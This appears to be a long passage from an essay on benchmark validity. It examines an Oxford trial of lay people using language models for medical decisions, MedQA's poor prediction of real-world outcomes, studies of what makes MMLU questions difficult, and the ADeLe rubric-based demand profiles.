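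Medical scores mostly come from exams. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors. A typical question describes a patient in a short paragraph, called a vignette, and asks for the diagnosis or the right drug. By 2024, leading models scored far above the passing standard of about 60%.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

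Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether such models help ordinary people. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean of Oxford led both this trial and the review of 445 benchmark papers.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about diet and lifestyle. They were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

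The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants judged up to two scenarios each, and each group gave 600 responses. In each response, the participant chose a level of care and listed all the conditions they considered relevant. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list, even if others were wrong.

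The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | Chose the right level of care when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each group that used a model, at most 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's would have. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which 43.0% of all responses did.

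The scoring makes the gap between models and people look somewhat larger than it is. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five or six has more chances of a match. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose one answer, and the models led by only 13 points on that measure. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better than the people with a model.

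### What the exam and the simulated patients predicted

To see whether MedQA could have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues selected 236 of its questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. They then compared each model's score on the questions about a condition, such as gallstones, with the results of people who used that model for the matching scenario. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their users' accuracy in choosing the level of care in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

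Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for a trial. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three models ten times. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten or none of them chose the right level of care. Where simulated patients did 10 points better on the level of care, real users did only 2 to 3 points better, and there was no relationship between the two groups' results on naming conditions.

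These correlations may be weak partly because both measures are noisy. If reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. Noise this large is plausible here. The tinnitus score rests on only six exam questions, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6), or 16 percentage points, for a model that would answer 80% of such questions correctly. The users' results have a standard error of about 6 points for each combination of model and scenario.

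A narrow range of scores, as among Shepard's licensed drivers, has a similar effect, which psychometricians call restriction of range. If *u* is the spread of scores in the sample divided by the spread in the whole population, a correlation *r* in the population shrinks in the sample to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread of scores in a sample lowers a correlation of 0.6 to 0.35. The trial had only three models, all strong for 2024, so it can't show whether people would do better with a model that had a much higher exam score. The 30 combinations mostly compare topics, which also differ in how familiar they are to the public.

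Neither problem explains how a model can score above 80% while its users score below 20%. Sixty responses per combination are too few for a precise estimate but enough to rule out chance as the cause of a gap that large.

### Where the right answers got lost

One possible explanation is that the exam doesn't measure medical knowledge. Another is that it measures this knowledge well, but advising the public takes other skills. A third is that the people gave the model too little information and made poor use of its replies.

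The models' results without users are strong evidence against the first explanation, at least for diagnosis. The models could not have memorised the cases, yet they named a relevant condition in about 95% of them. They chose the right kind of care in only 56% on average, so even people who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly. An American licensing exam may not cover whether a patient in Britain needs a hospital or an urgent appointment with a family doctor.

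The rest of the loss happened in two steps. When the models had to get their information from people, they named a relevant condition in 69% of cases, down from 95%. The people then named one in about a third of their written answers.

For the first step, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model could say. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) also found missing context and leading questions in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots.

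The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail, and two others focused their answers on a minor phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One person got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

In the second step, people had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two users apparently relied on how human or confident the model seemed.

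So the transcripts support both the second and third explanations, and it is hard to tell how much each accounts for. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors are trained to ask, so an incomplete message can count either as the user's omission or as the model's failure to ask questions. Exam vignettes never test this skill, because the writer has already turned the patient's complaint into an orderly case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap".

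Thirty transcripts are also a small sample, and readers can disagree about them. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged the models' conversational skills in twelve of the trial's dialogues. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

### A score can be valid for a construct and not for a use

A company that cites an exam score before releasing a health chatbot usually needs to show that people will make better medical decisions with the model, not just that the model knows much of what a doctor must know. The trial is strong evidence against using MedQA scores to support the claim about decisions. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about knowledge, because knowledge alone was never likely to be enough to improve people's decisions. The failed prediction would have counted more against the knowledge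 claim if the models had also done badly when given the complete scenarios.

This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone can defend a test against any failed prediction by saying that the outcome also required something else. The claim needs independent support, such as an experiment in which adding the missing skill improves the outcome while the model's knowledge stays the same.

Ten scenarios about common illnesses are also too little evidence for the knowledge claim. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should supply more from patient records. A hospital could test the same models on a public benchmark and on its own cases and, without sharing any records, report how well the scores agree. Developers would then use the benchmarks that most hospitals had validated.

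As a demonstration, they tested MedQA at a large academic medical center. For each exam question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes written by doctors that included the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then compared seven models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the matched patients. The last column below is calculated from the other three, not taken from their paper, and assumes that every question counts equally. It is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

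| Model | Exam questions | Matched patients | Patients, where the exam answer was right | Patients, where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

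The models ranked differently on the exam and on real patient notes. Llama 3, for example, came sixth on the exam and first on the notes. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but calculated from the seven pairs of scores, it is −0.06. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with knowledge.

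They also conclude that a correct exam answer is a poor predictor of success with similar patients, because the fourth column is only slightly higher than the third. But the third column includes the patients in the fourth, so this comparison understates the difference between right and wrong answers. Orpomed succeeded with 38% of patients when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 11% when it had not, and four other models show gaps of 17 to 36 points. For most of these models, then, the exam did measure knowledge that helped with real cases, even though it ranked the models badly.

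The lower accuracy on patients has several possible causes. MedQA offers a list of answers, and all the models did worse when the list was longer. Real notes mention many more medical concepts than vignettes do, and many are irrelevant. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching cases by the correct answer is crude, since two patients on the same drug may have little else in common.

### Trials with newer models

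The models in the Oxford trial are now far behind the leading ones. Later studies suggest that the first loss, between the person and the model, shrinks when the model interviews the person.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study in the Fitbit app, provides the clearest evidence. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five chat agents. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the agents chose themselves. The four interviewing agents were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions. An agent was counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported from a doctor. This result gives the second explanation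 the independent support it needed, because better questions improved accuracy without any additional medical training for the agents.

Self-reported diagnoses are a noisy criterion, and only 1,228 participants gave one. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the agents, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from patients' charts eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. The study had no control group and excluded emergencies. Doctors also received the list before the visit, so the final diagnoses were not fully independent of it.

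Both studies score the model's list, not the patient's conclusion from it, so they leave out the second loss, which was the larger one in the Oxford trial. Medical training may reduce that loss. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. The students presumably knew better than the Oxford participants which suggestions to believe. Their cases also left more room for the model to help. For one rare disease, nobody in the control group found the correct diagnosis.

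Outside medicine, a gap between benchmark scores and users' results persisted with models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. The researchers chose models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks and gave every participant four hours of training in using them. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks.

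The closest successor to the Oxford trial is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants judged common illnesses using either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and the investigators planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. The investigators do not seem to have published results yet, so it is still unclear whether lay people reach better conclusions with a newer model than with a search engine.

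## MMLU: predicting which questions are hard from their text

Researchers can look to the questions themselves to explain why models get one exam question right and another wrong, provided they know which models answered each one correctly. Neither a patient's diagnosis nor a correlation between two benchmarks explains this. MMLU, the exam that supplied nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests, is old but suits this purpose because question-by-question results exist for thousands of models.

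*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented MMLU as a test of both world knowledge and problem-solving ability. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set now in use has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. The total score doesn't measure knowledge and problem solving separately.

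### Difficulty as a sum of features

In 1973, Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which explains an item's difficulty in the Rasch model by the item's features. Mislevy, Almond and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment*, give a version with a remainder:

difficulty = (feature 1 × its weight) + (feature 2 × its weight) + … + remainder

Embretson's equation for matrix puzzles has this form, without the remainder. Psychometricians call such models explanatory item response models. The features come from a theory of how people solve the items. If the features don't predict difficulty, either the theory is wrong or the researcher measured them badly. A successful prediction supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a feature may only correlate with whatever makes the items hard.

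Embretson and Wetzel (1987), in *Component latent trait models for paragraph comprehension tests*, applied the method to reading tests. They assumed that a test-taker first builds a mental representation of the text and then chooses among the answers. Features that covered both stages predicted difficulty well. The stages also involved different abilities, so a single reading score combines the two. Mislevy and colleagues reported that similar features explained about 65% of the variance in difficulty on another reading test, part of an American exam for teachers.

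### Nine features of a question

Paquin and Jain (2026) used the approach in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* to find out whether MMLU tests knowledge or reasoning. They estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 1,000 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99, so random error in the estimates is not a serious problem.

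Software then computed nine features from the text of each question, ignoring the answer options. One of MMLU's law questions can illustrate them. An encyclopedia salesman named Seller passes a sign at Hermit's house that warns off salesmen and trespassers. He drives on, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The question is whether he can recover damages.

| Feature | What it measures | What it responds to in the example |
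|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Heaviest chain of linked operations | Seller reappears in later sentences, which links them |
| Reasoning nodes | Number of operations and the things they apply to | The length of the story |
| Dependency distance | Average distance between grammatically linked words | Long sentences with inserted clauses |
| Syntactic depth | Longest chain of grammatical links | Clauses inside clauses |
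| Entity density | Share of words that belong to named entities | "Seller" and "Hermit", if the software recognizes them as names |
| Word rarity | How uncommon the content words are | "Trespassers" |
| Concreteness | Human ratings of how concrete the words are | "House" and "driveway" |
| Meaning depth | Nesting of the meaning, without the grammar | What the sign tells the person who sees it |
| Negation | Words that a negation governs, adjusted for length | The ban on salesmen |

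Some of these are easy to compute by hand. In "Seller ignored the sign", the grammatical links are between "Seller" and "ignored" (one word apart), "the" and "sign" (one), and "ignored" and "sign" (two), so the average dependency distance is 4/3, or 1.33. For reasoning depth, the software gives each operation a weight, such as 1 for "and" and 4 for certain conditionals, and adds up the weights along the heaviest chain.

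Paquin and Jain treat entity density and word rarity as measures of how much factual knowledge a question demands. But Seller's case turns on a legal rule about the force a landowner may use against trespassers. The question doesn't state the rule, and none of the nine features measures how obscure it is. (The ADeLe Team instead rates such demands against a rubric.)

The reasoning features are doubtful too. The number of reasoning nodes correlates with question length at 0.985, so it is hardly more than a word count. After an adjustment for length, reasoning depth correlated at only 0.155 with the number of calculation steps in GSM8K problems, and it didn't track human difficulty ratings on MATH at all.

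### How much difficulty the features explain

The table shows the percentage of the variance in difficulty that each set of predictors explained on questions not used for fitting. The STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) category contains 3,153 of the questions. Paquin and Jain took this grouping from MMLU's designers.

| Predictors | All questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
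| Word count | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Text and option features together | 8.1% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Subject alone | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Sentence encoder | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |

The nine features predict a question's difficulty better than its word count does, but its section alone (law, for example) predicts difficulty about four times as well as the features do. The answer options also predict difficulty better than the question itself does. A question is harder when a wrong option closely resembles the right one, which fits Embretson and Wetzel's idea of a separate decision stage.

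The sentence encoder is a small language model that converts the question and its options into numbers. One small encoder can't show the limit for all methods, but Paquin and Jain treat its result as a ceiling and conclude that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose descriptions of what makes questions hard, such as the need to carry intermediate results forward, and a second one judge which questions fit each description. These judgements explained 37% of the difficulty of new questions in GSM8K, 58% in six logic tasks and 9% in Winogrande. Better features would probably explain more of the difficulty in MMLU too, though the comparison is loose because GSM8K and the logic tasks are much more uniform than MMLU.

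### Retrieval or reasoning

Paquin and Jain conclude that the total MMLU score mainly measures fact retrieval, not reasoning. About 78% of the questions are outside STEM, where they expect recall to matter more. They also argue that different features make questions hard in STEM and non-STEM subjects.

The regressions give little support to the first half of that argument. Outside STEM, the two retrieval features have almost no predictive value. A question whose entity density is one standard deviation higher is 0.001 standard deviations harder, and one with rarer words is very slightly easier. The strongest predictor there is reasoning depth, at 0.115. In STEM, the strongest predictor is entity density, at 0.140, compared with 0.073 for reasoning depth. If the features measured what their names suggest, these results would imply that the non-STEM questions test reasoning.

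It is more likely that the features are poor measures. Suppose the true number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.5, and reasoning depth correlated with the number of steps at 0.155, as in GSM8K. If depth had no other connection with difficulty, it would correlate with difficulty at 0.5 × 0.155, or about 0.08. So coefficients of 0.073 and 0.115 are compatible with a large effect of reasoning that the feature does not measure well.

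The second half of the argument depends on comparing each feature's effect in STEM and non-STEM questions. Questions in the same subject share sources, topics and formats, so they are not independent, and Paquin and Jain put the effective sample size closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. Five of the nine features had significantly different effects in the two groups when they ignored this. After they resampled by subject and corrected for testing nine features, only entity density did (p = 0.014). A joint test of all nine features gave p = 0.060.

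Each extra unit of reasoning depth added about as much to a question's difficulty in STEM (0.060) as in other subjects (0.062). If STEM tested reasoning and the other subjects tested recall, the effect of depth should have differed more than that of any other feature. The features together explained twice as much of the variance in STEM, but about 8% of random groups of 19 subjects produced a gap at least that large (p = 0.08).

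Paquin and Jain interpret the entity density result to mean that names add constraints to STEM problems but serve as memory cues in other subjects. The STEM result may instead reflect the amount of calculation required. spaCy, the software they used to find entities, also tags numbers and quantities by default. Unless they removed those tags, entity density partly measures how many numbers a question contains, and STEM questions with more numbers often require more calculation.

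### Two abilities that correlate at 0.965

Paquin and Jain also tested directly for separate abilities. They fitted a two-dimensional IRT model that gives each AI model one ability for STEM questions and another for the rest, and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.965. A second estimate, from test scores corrected for unreliability, was 0.977.

Both values are reliably below 1, so the abilities are not identical. But a correlation of 0.965 means they share about 93% of their variance (0.965²). To test whether the second ability improved predictions, the researchers hid 5% of the answers and predicted them with one ability and with two. The log-likelihood was 243.6 higher with two abilities, a clear statistical result. But the average gain over the 703,696 hidden answers was only 0.00035 per answer, enough to raise a predicted probability from 0.6000 to about 0.6002.

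The correlation covers models with 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and it might be lower among models of similar strength. It is also only roughly a correlation between reasoning and knowledge, because STEM includes college biology, much of which is recall, and non-STEM includes formal logic.

For most models, a separate STEM score would add little. For 83.5% of them, abilities in the two groups are within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A few models differ much more. Qwen2-72B, for example, is 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM, which would matter to someone choosing a model for scientific work.

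Paquin and Jain estimate how far relying on the total would mislead such a buyer. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 are not among the 50 best at STEM, a displacement of 22%. Much of this comes from the smaller number of STEM questions, since random sets of the same size give a displacement of 14.4% (p = 0.086). Sets of whole subjects chosen at random give 22.4%, about the same as STEM. They accept that the STEM figure is not independent evidence for separate abilities. It also includes noise, since near-duplicate models with almost the same total sometimes differed by as many as 23 places in the STEM ranking.

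### Stronger models and deeper questions

They also found that stronger models lose more accuracy as reasoning depth increases. A first analysis of the STEM questions gave a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and the effect of depth on its accuracy. But a simulation without any such tendency gave −0.90, because weak models score close to the 25% expected from guessing and their accuracy has little room to fall.

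After building guessing into the IRT model, Paquin and Jain still found a small effect:

log-odds of knowing the answer = a(θ − b) + (−0.300 − 0.086 × θ) × depth

where θ is ability, b difficulty, a discrimination, and depth is in standard deviations. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives (a − 0.086 × depth) × θ. The effect is therefore the same thing as a slightly lower discrimination for deeper questions. Stronger models may be worse at long chains of reasoning, as the researchers suggest, but deeper questions might also separate models less well because more of them are flawed, or because hardly any model can solve them in the way the leaderboard requires.

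### Answers without any working

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the leaderboard's procedure stores the likelihood a model assigns to each answer option. The model can't write out any working, so the estimated difficulties show how hard a question is for a model that has to answer at once.

Under those conditions, some of the mathematics questions barely measure anything. Takayama and Shimizu analysed 6,544 model entries, nearly all from the same leaderboard, and fitted each subject separately. The average discrimination was 1.93 for high school government and politics but 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions did not separate stronger from weaker models. The difficulty of such a question means little, because stronger models are hardly more likely to answer it correctly. When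 Paquin and Jain removed the questions with the lowest discrimination, the share of STEM difficulty that their features explained rose only to 8.6%.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning is a more direct way to find out how much reasoning MMLU needs. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models and found that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points on GSM8K but only 3 on MMLU. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that most of the gain on MMLU comes from questions where an equals sign appears in the question or the response, and these are mostly mathematical.

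These experiments are stronger evidence than the regressions that MMLU mainly tests knowledge, because they change how the models answer. They don't rule out that a model makes a short inference without writing it down, or that it saw the question in training, a possibility Kurtulush raises. Kurtulush also used only 800 consecutive MMLU questions, which may not represent all 57 subjects.

### Changing a question to test a feature

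Researchers can also change the questions. Cui and colleagues had a language model edit GSM8K problems to increase or reduce a particular demand on the solver. In one problem, four dogs need an average of 3 miles of exercise, and the solver uses the distances for three of them to work out the fourth. The easier version has three dogs. Edits meant to make problems harder lowered accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%.

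An edit can change more than the intended demand, since removing a dog also shortens the text. But edits give much stronger evidence that a demand causes difficulty than a correlation across existing questions does. Paquin and Jain have no comparable test, but one could replace the names in STEM questions with general descriptions, keep the numbers, and see whether accuracy rises.

A question can be hard because it or its reference answer contains an error, rather than because it demands more of the solver. Cui and colleagues found that about 1% of the GSM8K questions had a faulty reference answer, and these were among the hardest. In the part of MMLU that other researchers had rechecked, 6.25% of the questions had errors, and the faulty questions were much harder than the rest. Removing these questions did not change Paquin and Jain's conclusions.

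### Difficult for whom?

Paquin and Jain's comparison of STEM with other subjects tests item-side invariance, which holds if the same features make questions hard in both groups. Model-side invariance holds if equally able models of different kinds have the same chance of answering a given question correctly. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, names could make STEM questions harder but have no effect on history questions, even if equally able models from every family had the same chance of answering each question correctly.

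Paquin and Jain also tested whether a question's difficulty depends on the model, by comparing model families within bands of similar overall ability. They found that 43% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral models than for Llama models. The figure was 45% for Solar models and 30% for Yi models. Difficulties estimated from 99 early models and 606 recent ones correlated at 0.83, well below the 0.97 expected if they differed only by random error. A question's difficulty is therefore an average over whichever models the researchers included.

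Such an average can hide different patterns. For example, half of a group of models might solve problems step by step and get 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones right, while the other half have memorized some of the answers and get 70% right at any length. The whole group's accuracy would fall from 80% on short problems to 60% on long ones. A regression would correctly show that length makes problems harder for the group on average, but this would be false for the half that memorized answers.

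What a question demands also depends on the method used to solve it. Mislevy and colleagues describe two ways in which schoolchildren subtract mixed numbers. For 7⅗ − ⅘, one method separates the whole number from the fraction and borrows to turn 7⅗ into 6 and 8/5. The other converts 7⅗ to 38/5 and subtracts 4/5 without borrowing. Both give 6⅘. The feature "requires borrowing" would apply only to children who use the first method, and the text of the problem doesn't show which children those are.

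## ADeLe: rating what each question demands

None of the text features in the MMLU study captures how obscure the legal rule in Seller's case is. A person reading the case can judge this, and a language model may be able to as well. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 16,108 questions for eighteen kinds of demand, from logical reasoning to everyday knowledge. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Its questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), olympiad mathematics, and American college and law school admission tests.

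### Eighteen rubrics and a guessability score

For each kind of demand, a written rubric describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question that consists of ten easy additions and is marked correct only if all ten are right has a higher volume than a single addition, but takes no more skill with numbers.

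A separate score, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75.

In one of the easy questions, the solver has to find the new length of a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. The question's highest rating is a 2, for knowledge of formal sciences. The table gives all eighteen ratings for two other questions, a medical one about a 58-year-old man and one about population.

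| Rubric | What it covers | Medical question | Population question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in the material | 2 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation | Forming new concepts, analogies and abstractions | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant information | Recognising what helps solve the task | 2 | 2 |
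| Critical thinking | Monitoring and regulating several lines of thought | 2 | 1 |
| Calibration | Knowing what one knows and doesn't know | 1 | 1 |
| Mind modelling | Reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 3 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 2 | 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact | 0 | 0 |
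| Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and similar fields | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 | 1 |
| Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 2 | 1 |
| Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 4 | 0 |
| Social sciences | History, psychology, literature and similar fields | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
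| Volume | Time a competent person needs, on a logarithmic scale | 2 | 1 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each rubric, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than people could have supplied at a reasonable cost.

Five people rated fifty sampled questions per rubric, first separately and then by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements until they reach a consensus. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement among the five raters averaged 0.83 before the consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural sciences.

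Some of this agreement was easy to reach. On the spatial rubric, for instance, GPT-4o and the human raters both gave 29 of the 50 questions a 0. The sample also contained a few large errors. On applied science, the human raters gave "What are the results of fertilization?" a 0, presumably because it is basic biology, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

### From ratings to an ability

A question's eighteen ratings make up its demand profile. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, the researchers plot its success rate on questions at each level of the natural science rubric. A question that needs little natural science may still be hard because of its mathematics, and hardly any questions have only one demand. The researchers therefore include a question in the natural science curve only if none of its other ratings is higher. The medical question is rated 4 for natural sciences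 but 5 for applied sciences, so it counts only toward the applied science curve.

They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in natural science. The filter left 3,785 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability. The model answers more than half of the level 3 questions correctly and fewer than half of the level 5 questions.

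The model's average accuracy on the 3,785 questions was 62%. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower that average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3. The calculation also uses no other model's answers, so adding new models can't change the result, although it can change an IRT ability or a factor score.

At the extremes, the number is harder to interpret. The researchers actually compute ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. If *m* is the level at which the curve crosses 50% and *k* is its steepness, then

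ability = ln(1 + e^(k × m)) / k

For *m* = 4.3 and *k* = 1, this gives an ability of 4.31, almost the same as the crossing point. But a weak model that succeeds only half the time even at level 0 has *m* = 0, and with *k* = 0.5 its ability is 1.39. Very strong models have abilities above 5, the highest level in the rubrics. Those values come from extending the curve, which the researchers constrain by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. This assumed point has half of the total weight in the fit.

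The scale doesn't depend on any population of models, but it is defined in terms of people. According to Zhou and colleagues, a question is at level *l* if a group of 10^*l* people would have a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. At level 2, the group has 100 people, so if a share *p* of people can answer, then 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.95, and *p* is about 3%. Surely far more than 3% of people can work out the length of Miranda's picture. In practice, the levels seem to follow the wording of the rubrics rather than this definition, and a 4 in logic may not be as demanding as a 4 in history.

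The study produced ability profiles for fifteen models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Knowledge abilities mostly rose with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at finding relevant information, even when small. They also did better at mind modelling, but that result is based on fewer than 350 questions.

### What benchmarks claim and what they demand

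Demand profiles can also show whether a benchmark's label is accurate. The researchers want a benchmark to have enough questions at a range of levels for each demand it is supposed to measure (sensitivity) and little demand for anything else (specificity). Failures of sensitivity and specificity are close to the two ways Messick said a test can fail, underrepresentation and irrelevant variance.

The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also depend considerably on nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The questions in benchmarks of reasoning about time, such as TimeQA, cover too narrow a range of demand levels to separate better models from worse ones.

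The ADeLe Team later summarized these comparisons as a validity percentage for each of fourteen benchmarks. It sorted the rubrics into those that a benchmark's makers claimed but its questions did not measure, those both claimed and measured, and those measured but not claimed. The percentages fit the number of rubrics both claimed and measured divided by the total number listed.

| Benchmark | Demands listed | Both claimed and measured | Validity |
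|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| LiveBench Math | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Nine others, including LSAT, SAT and TimeQA | 2 to 6 | 0 | 0% |

A validity of 0% for the LSAT questions means only that no demand passed both tests. The questions may still require reasoning and reading, because a benchmark can fail the first test by having all its questions at similar levels of a demand. A set of uniformly difficult logic problems would get 0% for logic, although it could reasonably be used to test whether a model can solve difficult logic problems.

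The ratio also depends on how the team translated each benchmark's stated purpose into its own rubrics. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about when events happened, but no rubric covers that, so the team listed quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and everyday knowledge instead. Omni-Math's list includes attention and the ability to find relevant information. If these were counted as abilities outside the benchmark's stated purpose, one could object that an olympiad problem partly tests whether the solver can see which facts matter. As Messick pointed out, people can disagree about what is irrelevant to a construct. The profiles are informative, but the single percentage hides too many of these decisions to be of much use.

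### Benchmarks labelled "reasoning"

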